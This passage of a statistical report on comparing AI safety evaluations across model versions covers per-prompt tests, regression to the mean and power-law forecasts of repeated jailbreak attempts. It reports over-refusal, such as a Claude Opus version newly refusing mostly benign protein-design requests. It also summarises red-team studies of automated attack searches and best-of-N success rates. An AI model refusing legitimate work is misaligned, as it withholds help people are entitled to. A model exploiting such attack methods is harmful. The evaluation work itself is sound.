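A good null calibration could correct for this, but Cacioli's may not. Cacioli permuted the version labels 1,000 times. For Qwen, the 306 improvements exceeded the 95th percentile of 299, but the 254 declines did not. For Llama, Cacioli reports that both counts, 321 and 270, exceeded the 95th percentile of 229. We would get almost exactly those percentiles by assigning a random direction to each of 560 changed items for Qwen and 426 for Llama. If the permutation worked this way, it tested whether improvements outnumbered declines, not whether the items changed by more than noise. The Llama comparison would also have set counts from 591 changed items against a threshold based on 426. Those 426 items included about 220 improvements and 206 declines, and neither count exceeds 229.

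Even so, there is good evidence of change in both directions, because many of the changes were very large. For Qwen, accuracy moved by 0.4 or more on about 472 of the 560 changed items (84%). At most 306 of these were improvements, so at least 166 were declines. Chance would produce only about 38 declines of that size even if the noise were as large as possible, which would require 50% accuracy on all 652 analyzed items under both versions.

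Cacioli also compared the index with single answers at temperature 0 for Llama. Of the 425 items that the index classified as changed, 179 (42%) showed no change in the single answers. Of the 329 items whose single answers flipped, the index classified 83 (25%) as unchanged. These 83 are about 5% of the unchanged items, not 25% as the abstract states. Since the index also has errors, Xu and Wu's comparison with 50 responses is a better guide to how unreliable single answers are.

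### What is known about refusals and harm

No published study appears to have applied this design to harm or refusal scores, with repeated responses from two versions, a test for each prompt and a calibrated null. The closest is *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design, giving each prompt to every model five times. The prompts came in sets of three that described a similar task with a benign, borderline or dual-use target (one that could also be used to cause harm).

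Three of the models were successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Almost nothing changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, where three pairs of responses went from answer to refusal and three went the other way. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 112 pairs went from answer to refusal and only one went the other way. By majority vote over the five responses, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and it answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Twenty-one of those 23 prompts had benign targets, so most of the new refusals were of legitimate requests. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt.

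Weidener and colleagues applied McNemar's test to 703 pairs of responses as if they were independent, but up to five pairs came from the same prompt. This greatly overstates the amount of evidence. The conclusion still holds, because 23 changes in one direction and none in the other would be extremely unlikely by chance even if we count each prompt only once.

Weidener and colleagues did not test whether the effect was uniform across prompts, but their results suggest that it wasn't. Opus 4.6 answered roughly 31 of the 47 benign prompts. Opus 4.7 refused 21 of those and still answered about ten. Each version gave nearly the same result on all five tries at a prompt, so sampling noise can't explain this split. The researchers also found signs that a filter, rather than the model itself, produced many of the refusals. This report counts the filter as part of the version.

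Other studies run successive models on the same material but compare only averages or overall distributions, which don't show how much the difference between models varied from prompt to prompt. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, and the rate of misconduct fell in five families and rose in four. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared the distributions of harm ratings for eight models and reported refusals separately, because including them would make a model that refuses more often look safer.

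### Regression to the mean

Selecting prompts by their measured scores can make an unchanged model seem safer, as in the earlier example of testing only prompts with room to improve, or make a safer model seem more dangerous. Suppose an evaluator runs each prompt ten times on both versions and selects those whose harm score rose by at least 0.2. Under the equal shift, about 64 prompts would qualify, even though every prompt became safer by 0.05, because chance made their old scores too low, their new scores too high, or both. If the evaluator collected new responses to the same 64 prompts, their harm scores would fall by 0.05 on average. This is called regression to the mean: extreme measurements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

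The same problem affects claims that a safety change worked best on the most dangerous prompts. In the equal-shift case with ten responses per prompt, a prompt whose measured old score was 0.10 higher would appear to have improved by about 0.023 more, even though the true effect was unrelated to the old score.

Cacioli's results show a strong pattern of this kind. Among 454 items that Llama 3 answered correctly at most 20% of the time, 163 improved and none got worse. Among 187 items that it answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. Some of this was inevitable so close to the ends of the scale. Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law, and Cacioli argues from this that regression to the mean can't be the whole explanation. The argument is weaker than it looks because the two families may have started with different accuracies in each subject, and regression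 would then affect their subjects differently.

Evaluators can avoid measuring a false improvement by using separate responses to choose prompts and to measure the effect. With ten responses per prompt from the old version, for example, they can use five to find the most dangerous prompts and the other five as the baseline for calculating how much those prompts improved. The noise in the second set did not affect which prompts were chosen, so it does not bias the result. Swapping the two sets, repeating the calculation and averaging the results recovers some of the precision lost by splitting. When prompts are chosen because they seemed to get worse, both versions' scores influenced the choice, so both versions need new responses.

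## Which kinds of prompt changed?

Testing prompts one at a time shows which ones to repair, but not what to expect from requests outside the test set. For that, an evaluator needs average effects within groups of similar prompts, such as those on the same topic or in the same language.

Suppose a classifier has flagged the 200 prompts in the four-case example that were risky under the old version. The average effects on flagged and other prompts are:

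| New version | Flagged prompts | Other prompts | Share of effect variance between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shift | −0.05 | −0.05 | no variance to explain |
| Concentrated | −0.25 | 0 | 44% |
| Mixed | −0.40 | +0.0375 | 80% |
| Swapped | −0.55 | +0.075 | 63% |

The rest of the variance is within the groups. In the concentrated case, this is more than half of the variance, because the flag doesn't separate the 100 repaired prompts from the 100 that the change didn't repair.

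### Testing the difference between groups

When each group is tested separately, the same improvement can be significant in a large group and not in a small one. Under the equal shift, every prompt improves by 0.05. With ten responses per prompt, that would be about seven standard errors in a topic with 450 prompts but only one and a half in a topic with 20. A common mistake is to conclude from such results that the change worked only in the groups where it was significant.

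The right comparison is between the two effects. If d₁ and d₂ are the average measured effects in two groups, with standard errors SE₁ and SE₂, the test statistic is

z = (d₁ − d₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Statisticians call this a test of interaction, because it tests whether the effect of the version depends on the group. With G groups, the evaluator can add up the squared distances from the overall effect d̄, which weights each group by 1/SE²:

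Q = Σ (d_g − d̄)² / SE_g²

If the groups' true effects are equal, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom in large samples. The result depends on the scale, as it does for a uniform shift.

### Do the recorded features explain anything?

An evaluator may have recorded dozens of features, including continuous ones such as a prompt's length, and have no particular groups in mind. Yu (2026), in *A Variance-Based Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, tests all of them together. Write τ(x) for the average effect among cases with features x. The test asks whether the variance of τ(x) across cases is zero, which would mean that the features explain none of the variation in effects. It works as follows:

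1. Calculate a signal for each case that equals, on average, the true effect for cases with the same features. When each case was seen under only one version, the signal combines predicted outcomes under both versions with a correction based on the actual outcome. In a paired design, the measured difference between the two scores already has this property.
2. Measure the average squared distance between the signals and the overall average effect.
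3. Measure the average squared distance between the signals and the effects that a model predicts from the features.
4. Subtract the second distance from the first. The result estimates how much of the effect variance the features explain.

In the concentrated case, with ten responses per prompt, the first distance is 0.045. Using the classifier's flag as the only feature reduces it to 0.035, so the flag explains 0.010 of the effect variance of 0.0225.

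If the features explain nothing, the two distances are nearly identical in any one sample, and the usual standard error for their difference is not valid. Yu therefore calculates each distance on a different half of the held-out data. Yu uses the same fitted models for both halves, so errors in those models largely cancel.

In simulations with 50 features and a constant effect, this test gave false alarms 3.8% to 5.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% to 98.8% for two older tests. Splitting the data reduces the test's power. With 250 cases, it detected uneven effects 34% to 95% of the time, depending on the pattern and the learning algorithm. With 1,000 cases, it detected them at least 97.5% of the time. A version without the split had a false-alarm rate below 1% and detected every uneven effect, even with 250 cases. But the simulated variation was large, so we can't tell which version would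 be better at finding small differences.

Yu also applied the test to a job-training program, comparing 185 trainees with 15,992 people from a national survey, and found strong evidence that the program's effect on earnings varied with recorded traits (p < 0.01). Because people were not randomly assigned to the two groups, unrecorded differences between the groups could produce the same result. One of the older tests found no significant variation (p = 0.40). Yu suggests that this older test lacked power, but it had detected every uneven effect in the simulations.

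A null result from any such test may only mean that nobody recorded the feature that matters. Yu notes that individual effects can vary even when the average effect is the same for every combination of features, as in the swapped case when every topic has the same mix of prompts. Paired data can reveal this when the estimated effect variance is clearly above zero but the features explain almost none of it. The evaluator should then read the prompts that changed most and look for something else they have in common.

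### Groups chosen after seeing the results

An evaluator who searches the results for a pattern will usually find one. Suppose the 1,000 prompts cover 20 topics of 50 prompts each, and the new version is the equal shift, so every topic has the same true drop. With ten responses per prompt, each topic's effect has a standard error of about 0.02. The largest observed drop will typically be about 0.09 and the smallest about 0.01. Reporting only those two topics would suggest a ninefold difference that doesn't exist. Controlling the false discovery rate, as for individual prompts, helps if the evaluator listed the topics beforehand, but it can't correct for groupings that someone tried informally and dropped.

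Such a pattern must be confirmed with fresh data. New responses to the same prompts can confirm that those 50 prompts changed more than the others. To claim that the topic as a whole changed more, the evaluator also needs new prompts from it, because the old ones may be unrepresentative. If the 100 repaired prompts in the concentrated case were scattered at random over the topics, the topics' true average effects would still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. One solution is to set aside half of the prompts at the start, search for patterns in the other half, and test only the best candidates on the reserved prompts.

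### Refusing more, or telling requests apart?

One grouping deserves a place in every safety comparison: harmful prompts and harmless ones. A model can refuse more harmful requests because it has become stricter about everything, or because it has become better at recognizing harm. Log-odds separate the two:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
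| Old version | 80% | 10% | 3.6 |
| Stricter version | 90% | 20% | 3.6 |
| More selective version | 90% | 10% | 4.4 |

The stricter version raises the log-odds of refusal by 0.81 in both groups, so the gap in log-odds between the groups stays the same. The two new versions would get equal scores on an evaluation that used only harmful prompts.

Strictness accounts for much of the difference between existing models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that did better on two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, usually did worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77).

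Training can also change how a model treats harmless requests while its treatment of harmful ones stays about the same. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained several small models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. They varied only the format of those safe responses, which could contain a stock refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that"), the reasons for refusing, or both. Llama 3.1 8B then complied with these shares of requests:

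| Format of the safe responses | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest-Safe (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Refusal only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern. Leaving out the stock refusal raised its compliance on the harmless sets from 49% to 75% and from 55% to 77%, and on the harmful sets from 1% to 4% and from 0% to 6%.

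Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals make models react to alarming words instead of the request's meaning. The table alone doesn't quite prove that the models became more selective, because small differences between rates near zero are large in log-odds. For Llama, the log-odds gap between XSTest-Safe and MaliciousInstruct grew only from 3.4 to 3.6 without the stock refusal, which is close to what a general fall in strictness would produce. The gap between XSTest-Safe and AdvBench grew from 3.4 to 4.8. Both comparisons depend on a handful of harmful responses.

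Four harder benchmarks give better evidence. On these, Llama complied with an average of 20% of harmful requests without the stock refusal and 21% with it. For Mistral, the figures were 15% and 16%. Since the models complied with many more harmless requests but about the same share of these harmful ones, they probably did become better at telling the two apart.

### One safety parameter for all prompts

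Item response theory, which psychometricians developed for exams, describes what a general change in strictness should do to each prompt. It treats models as test-takers and prompts as test items. In the usual form, the log-odds that model m responds safely to prompt j are

aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)

Here θₘ is the model's safety parameter, bⱼ is the prompt's difficulty, and aⱼ is the prompt's discrimination, which measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Discrimination in this sense does not measure how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

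If two versions differ only in θ, the log-odds of a safe response to prompt j change by aⱼ(θ_new − θ_old), where aⱼ is the prompt's discrimination. Since the aⱼ are normally positive, every prompt moves in the same direction. If the aⱼ are also equal, the log-odds change by the same amount on every prompt. Otherwise, prompts with larger aⱼ move more. Suppose θ rises by 0.5 and two prompts each start with a 50% chance of a safe response. The chance rises to 62% if the discrimination is 1 and to 82% if it is 3.

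Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models on 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks. On every benchmark, they rejected the hypothesis that all prompts have equal discrimination, meaning equal sensitivity to the underlying trait. Discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten within each benchmark, so even a change in a single trait would affect some prompts much more than others. However, these estimates come from differences between models, and retraining one model may affect prompts in different proportions.

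The safety parameter can also separate models with nearly perfect scores. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on a set of 1,000 prompts from Anthropic, but their estimated safety parameters ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe responses, and a score of 0.999 means one. The difference is real, but one unsafe response is very little evidence for placing a model at the top of the scale.

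A single parameter misses much of the variation between models. In the comparison of eight benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the variance in models' results, and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues interpret the three as refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The contextual harm factor is based on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight that score responses by matching text strings, so it may partly reflect the scoring method.

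### Differential item functioning

A prompt shows differential item functioning, a departure from the single-parameter pattern, if two groups of models with the same overall safety respond to it differently. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench prompts. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal ability and compared OpenAI models (21 in total) with Anthropic models (11 in total) within each band. To see how large a difference chance could produce, they simulated 5,000 sets of results with no differential functioning.

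Thirteen prompts exceeded the threshold. HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests inside a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Models that do well on one type don't always do well on the others. When Stewart and colleagues matched models on their ability within each type, only one prompt still exceeded the threshold, so most of the differences that seemed specific to single prompts may have been differences between types. But Stewart and colleagues caution that matching within a type can also hide real differences between the developers, because it uses the same prompts that the test examines.

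They also compared closed models with open ones. The average scores differed widely (0.776 and 0.507), but no prompt showed differential functioning. We would expect this if the two groups differed mainly in overall strictness, although with so few models the test could have missed moderate exceptions.

The same idea applies to two versions of one model if each answers every prompt many times. The evaluator takes the difficulty and discrimination of each prompt from other models' results, estimates θ for both versions, and checks whether each prompt moved by aⱼ(θ_new − θ_old). This check shows only how a prompt changed relative to the others. If 900 prompts became safer and 100 stayed the same, the 100 would stand out even though none became more dangerous.

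A related method doesn't need the old version's responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible, either on all prompts or only on some, such as those in the model's weakest category of harm. They calculated how improbable each model's pattern of safe and unsafe responses was, given its estimated θ. This statistic flagged at least 80% of the cases where the caution was limited to some prompts, at a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary models. An increase in caution on every prompt changes θ instead, so detecting it requires an earlier estimate of θ to compare against.

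### Images and text in eight multimodal models

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* is a direct comparison of versions by type of prompt. Its 726 prompts form 363 pairs, one with an image and an equivalent with text only. Four models answered them in the first phase and their successors in the second, and annotators rated each response for harm. The attack success rate below is essentially the share of ratings above "not at all harmful":

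| Old and new model | With image | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 9% to 27% | 30% to 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 5% to 19% | 12% to 20% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 61% to 50% | 63% to 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 47% to 35% | 31% to 33% |

These figures come from the full results table. The paper's main text gives different rates for the first phase, including a much lower one for GPT-4o on text.

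For GPT, harm rose by 18 points on prompts with images and fell by 4 points on text prompts. The study's regression treats the 82,256 ratings as independent, although each response received at least a dozen. When each response is counted only once, the 22-point difference between these changes is still about five standard errors.

Seventeen annotators worked on the first phase and twelve on the second, so stricter annotators in the second phase could explain some of the overall rise for GPT and Claude. The interaction is more reliable than the overall change, because a stricter annotator would probably raise the ratings for both kinds of prompt.

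Refusals changed much more than harm did. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, stock refusals fell from 63% of ratings to 0.4%, while other harmless responses rose from 18% to 73%. For Claude, stock refusals fell from 13% to 1%. The paper's table shows that GPT-4o refused most often in the first phase and Qwen Omni in the second, although the paper attributes Claude's low harm rates to frequent refusals.

### Categories of harm in four Gemma generations

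Mitra ran the automated search for prompts that get around safeguards separately on each Gemma generation, three times with different random seeds. The table gives the average percentage of the resulting prompts that drew a harmful response, with the standard deviation across seeds:

| Category | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 70.4 ± 4.2 | 47.2 ± 34.8 | 83.3 ± 8.3 | 1.9 ± 3.2 |
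| Misinformation | 7.4 ± 4.2 | 16.7 ± 2.8 | 79.6 ± 5.8 | 52.8 ± 30.9 |
| Copyright | 20.4 ± 6.4 | 34.3 ± 18.5 | 15.7 ± 4.2 | 25.0 ± 38.5 |
| Chemical and biological | 13.0 ± 3.2 | 7.4 ± 8.5 | 15.7 ± 15.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| All seven categories | 21.3 ± 3.7 | 19.0 ± 10.6 | 33.7 ± 1.3 | 12.3 ± 4.2 |

Gemma 4 was the safest generation overall. Harmful responses about cybercrime nearly disappeared, but more than half of the misinformation prompts still succeeded. An average across prompt categories would hide both results.

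With only three seeds per generation, a two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.10. There are only 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and the most extreme division and its mirror image make up 2 of them. Mitra makes no claims of statistical significance. Single seeds also dominate some averages. For example, Gemma 4's three copyright rates were 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%.

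The 81-point fall in cybercrime from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 is still convincing because it is far larger than the spread between seeds, but the fall in misinformation is not convincing. The judge adds further uncertainty, since a larger model confirmed 18 of 21 harmful labels for cybercrime but only 6 of 9 for misinformation and 5 of 10 for copyright.

Because each search produced its own prompts, these results also don't show how responses to any particular prompt changed. Mitra ran one comparison on a fixed set of 400 prompts. The four generations, in order, gave harmful responses to 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6% of them. Gemma 3 was again the least safe, but Mitra ran each model only once.

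### Can an evaluator predict which prompts will get worse?

If some measurable signal predicted which prompts a model would answer worse after an update, developers could check those prompts first. Sheng and Lu looked for such a signal in six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. They did not study harm or refusals. They scored each signal by the probability that it ranks a test item that got worse above one that didn't, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

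The old model's low confidence in an answer predicted whether that answer would get worse in some comparisons but not others. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, low confidence scored between 0.74 and 0.84 as a predictor for five updates within a model generation or to the next one. For the much larger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, it scored 0.30, so the answers that got worse tended to be the confident ones. On the programming test HumanEval, it scored between 0.44 and 0.64.

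The new model's confidence was the best signal for multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on the same knowledge test. Those scores cover only questions the old model answered correctly, which a developer can't identify without an answer key. On all questions, it scored only 0.59 to 0.63. For programming and harder mathematics, comparing the probabilities the two models gave the same answer improved results most often, but the gains varied between updates, and combining signals rarely helped.

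Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they describe showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three of its 164 problems. In the other two, using the old model lost about as many correct answers as it restored.

They suggest that the best signal depends on the form of the answer. A multiple-choice answer is a single decision, so the model's confidence in it captures most of the risk, whereas a program can fail because of one line in otherwise fluent code. This hypothesis doesn't explain why signals also varied between updates on the same test. That may be partly because their labels come from single answers, so low confidence may partly predict flips that involve hardly any change in the model.

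## Did rare and severe harms change in the same way as the average?

Someone who wants a harmful response can send the same request again and again, and needs only one success. If a prompt's harm probability is p and every attempt starts a new conversation, the chance of at least one harmful response in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that under one version, every prompt has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful response on each attempt. Over 100 attempts, each prompt has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of drawing at least one. Under another version, 1% of the prompts always draw a harmful response and the rest never do. Both versions average 1% on a single attempt, but under the second, the average chance of at least one harmful response is still 1% after 100 attempts, because repeating a prompt never changes the outcome.

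The second version is nevertheless worse if attackers know which prompts it fails on, because those prompts work on the first attempt. Against the first version, they would need 100 attempts on average. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if attackers draw a new prompt at random for each attempt instead of repeating one, the chance of success depends only on average harm. That chance would then be 63% after 100 attempts under both versions.

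The four new versions in the four-case example have the same average harm, but repeated attempts separate them. The table gives the chance of at least one harmful response, averaged over the 1,000 prompts:

| Attempts at the same prompt | Old version | Equal shift | Concentrated | Mixed | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 40% | 30% | 34% | 37% | 30% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% | 69% | 73% | 52% |
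| 30 | 97% | 83% | 96% | 97% | 83% |

The mixed version cut average harm by a quarter, but from the seventh attempt on it is slightly more dangerous than the old version. Over ten attempts, the drop from 0.60 to 0.20 on the risky prompts lowers the chance of at least one success only from almost 100% to 89%. The rise from 0.10 to 0.40 on 100 other prompts matters more, because it raises that chance from 65% to 99%.

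Putting measured scores into the formula gives results that are too low on average. If one of ten recorded responses to a prompt was harmful, the formula gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, for five attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses an unbiased estimate: the share of all possible groups of five recorded responses that include a harmful one. Here that share is 50%. This method needs at least as many recorded responses per prompt as attempts, so estimating the risk of 1,000 attempts from 100 responses requires a statistical model.

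### The prompts that almost never fail

The usual model is a beta distribution of the harm probability p across prompts. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), and its average is α/(α + β). A smaller α puts more prompts near zero, and a larger β leaves fewer prompts with high probabilities.

Suppose we pick a prompt at random and send it repeatedly. The chance that the first response is harmless is β/(α + β). Each harmless response is evidence that we picked one of the safer prompts. After j harmless responses in a row, the chance that the next one is also harmless is (β + j)/(α + β + j). The chance S(k) that all k responses are harmless is the product of these chances:

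S(k) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

For large k, this is approximately

S(k) ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. A curve of this kind, in which one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another, is a power law.

The exponent depends only on α because, after k attempts, nearly every prompt whose probability of a harmful response is well above 1/k has produced one. Most of the remaining prompts have probabilities below about 1/k, and their share is proportional to k^(−α).

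A safety change can therefore lower average harm without changing the exponent. Suppose the old version has α = 0.5 and β = 2, so its average harm is 0.20. A new version could reach 0.15 by raising β to 2.83 or by lowering α to 0.35. The share of prompts that have not yet produced a harmful response would be:

| Attempts | Old version | β raised | α lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 85% | 85% |
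| 10 | 39% | 45% | 51% |
| 100 | 13% | 16% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 4.2% | 5.1% | 10.5% |

To do as much damage as 1,000 attempts did against the old version, an attacker would need about 1,500 attempts if β changed and about 13,500 if α changed.

### How well does the model predict repeated attempts?

If each attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Earlier studies had found that averages over many prompts follow a power law instead. Schaeffer and colleagues explained the difference by proving that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of p across prompts behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. The beta distribution is one example, with b = α.

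They tested this on 2024 data from Hughes and colleagues, who made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench prompts. Six models followed a power law, with exponents from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. At these exponents, once most prompts have produced a harmful response, halving the share that haven't takes about 15 times as many attempts for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 4 times as many for GPT-4o mini.

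A seventh model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the law, and its risk rose faster than any power law. Every prompt produced a harmful response within the permitted attempts, so the model lacked the group of very resistant prompts that slows the curve. No fixed set of prompts can follow a power law forever. The curve eventually depends on the single most resistant prompt, and it either falls exponentially or, if that prompt never produces a harmful response, levels off. The four-case example doesn't follow a power law either, because none of its prompts has a probability below 0.05.

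Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the attempts in the data were not strictly independent, because Hughes and colleagues sent them in batches and stopped working on a prompt once it had produced a harmful response. Schaeffer and colleagues also propose a way to forecast the exponent from fewer attempts, but measured its accuracy only on simulated data.

Feng and colleagues tested forecasts on real responses. They made 10,000 attempts on each of the same 159 prompts, for every combination of three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. They then used only 100 attempts per prompt to predict the result of 1,000. If R(K) is the share of prompts with at least one harmful response in K recorded attempts, the prediction for k attempts is

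R(k) ≈ 1 − [1 − R(K)] × (K/k)^α

For example, if 75% of prompts have failed after 100 attempts and α is 0.37, the predicted share after 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.25 × 0.43, or 89%.

These predictions were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average. Putting the measured scores into the simple formula gave an average error of 12.04 points, largely because the formula assumes that a prompt that produced no harmful responses in 100 attempts never will.

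One of their comparisons shows why α matters. Against GPT-4.1 mini, with one of the judges, the fitted α was 0.16 for one attack and 0.37 for another. The fitted distributions imply that the first attack succeeds about 27% of the time on a single attempt and the second about 15%. But the second was ahead by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of prompts, compared with 75% for the first. The ranking of two model versions could also reverse as the number of attempts grows. Both the formula and this example show that a small α makes risk grow more slowly, although Feng and colleagues write at one point that it makes risk grow quickly.

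The beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the twelve combinations. The largest error, about 6 points, came from one of the other three. The distribution also can't account for prompts that never fail, such as those a filter always blocks. If there are such prompts, the risk levels off below 100%, and the statistical model needs an extra parameter for their share. Feng and colleagues did not test the most expensive frontier models or a second set of prompts. Their forecasts underestimated the risk more often than they overestimated it, which is the more dangerous error in a safety forecast.

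### Comparing the worst scores

If the judge grades severity, an evaluator can compare whole distributions using stochastic dominance, a concept from economics and finance that has a stronger and a weaker form.

The new version is safer in the first-order sense if, at every threshold, the share of scores above it is no larger than under the old version. In terms of F(x), the share of scores that are x or less,

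F_new(x) ≥ F_old(x) for every x

Anyone who prefers less harm to more should then prefer the new version's distribution.

Often the two curves cross, and neither version is safer in this sense. The second-order comparison uses tail averages. Let T(q) be the average of the worst q per cent of scores. The new version is safer in the second-order sense if

T_new(q) ≤ T_old(q) for every q

T(100) is the ordinary average, so the average can't be higher either. This weaker condition is enough for anyone who prefers less harm and gives extra weight to severe harm.

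If we treat the harm probabilities in the four-case example as scores, the equal-shift, concentrated and swapped versions are all safer than the old version in the first-order sense. The mixed version is not, because more of its prompts score above 0.10 than in the old version. But it is safer in the second-order sense, because the average score falls from 0.60 to 0.40 for the worst 10% of prompts and from 0.43 to 0.27 for the worst 30%.

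Yet the mixed version is more dangerous after ten attempts. Tail averages give extra weight to the prompts that fail most often, but the differences between those prompts hardly matter after repeated attempts. First-order dominance guarantees a lower average risk for any number of attempts, while second-order dominance doesn't.

To study severe harm, the evaluator should compare the severity of individual responses, not each prompt's average. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 3 (most severe), a prompt averages 0.3 whether one response in ten scores 3 or three in ten score 1, if the rest score 0.

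### A test for dominance

Researchers had already used first-order dominance to compare machine-learning models. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, developed a second-order test and applied it to language models. They argue that an average and a standard deviation summarize risk poorly. If every response from the old version has a severity of 1 and the new version makes a tenth of them harmless, no response is worse, but the average plus one standard deviation rises from 1.0 to 1.2.

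Exact dominance is hard to establish from a sample, because the condition must hold at every q. The test therefore uses a violation ratio. For each q, the evaluator squares the difference between the two versions' total harm in the worst q per cent of scores. The ratio is the sum of these squares where the new version is worse, divided by the sum over all q. It is 0 if the new version is safer in the second-order sense and 1 if the old one is. The evaluator chooses a threshold below one half and uses resampling to check that the true ratio is probably below it.

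Nitsure and colleagues compared five open models by the toxicity of their continuations of about 20,000 texts. MosaicML's MPT 30B ranked as the least toxic and Llama 2 70B as the most toxic. First- and second-order tests gave the same ranking in most cases, so the second-order test added little here. Changing the judge's input had a larger effect. Falcon 40B moved from fourth place to second when the judge scored each continuation together with the original text.

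The violation ratio can also hide exactly the change that a safety evaluator fears most. Consider these severity grades for 1,000 responses from each version:

| Severity | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (safe) | 900 | 935 |
| 1 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 |
| 3 (most severe) | 10 | 20 |

The share of harmful responses falls from 10% to 6.5%, and average severity falls from 0.15 to 0.12. But the number of the most severe responses doubles, and the average severity of the worst 2% of responses rises from 2.5 to 3.0. Because the violation is confined to a small part of the distribution, the violation ratio is about 0.003, far below 0.08, the strictest nonzero threshold that Nitsure and colleagues used. The new version would therefore pass a test at that threshold as the safer one.

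It therefore makes sense to report tail averages for a few values of q, and the number of responses with the highest severity, alongside any test. The test also assumes continuous scores, but a four-grade scale is discrete.

### Severity after safe-completion training

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes a safety change that altered both how severe the model's failures were and how common they were. The older training taught the model to comply or refuse depending on the request. The new training multiplies a response's helpfulness score by its safety score to get the reward, and more severe violations get lower safety scores. A slightly unsafe answer can therefore still earn some reward, but a severely unsafe one earns none.

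OpenAI compared two otherwise similar models, one trained with refusal training and one with safe-completion training, so the difference between them measures the effect of the training method. It also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times, and another model graded the responses. In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer but barely changed safety on openly malicious prompts. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on both, by 9 and 10 percentage points. In both comparisons, the unsafe responses from the model with safe-completion training were less severe.

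Severity among unsafe responses can be misleading because it depends on how many mild failures there are. If unsafe responses rise from 20 to 40 between versions while severe ones stay at 10, the severe share halves, but there is as much severe harm as before. This matters for the controlled experiment, where the model with safe-completion training did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit acts. OpenAI suggests that the additional failures were probably mild.

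The problem doesn't arise for GPT-5 Thinking on a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks. Of its unsafe responses, 14.7% posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe responses, so the share of all responses that posed moderate or high harm must have fallen by more than 65%.

Human ratings give the clearest answer, because they cover all responses. Reviewers compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior without knowing which model wrote them or what OpenAI's policy was. They rated each response as unsafe, borderline unsafe, borderline safe or safe:

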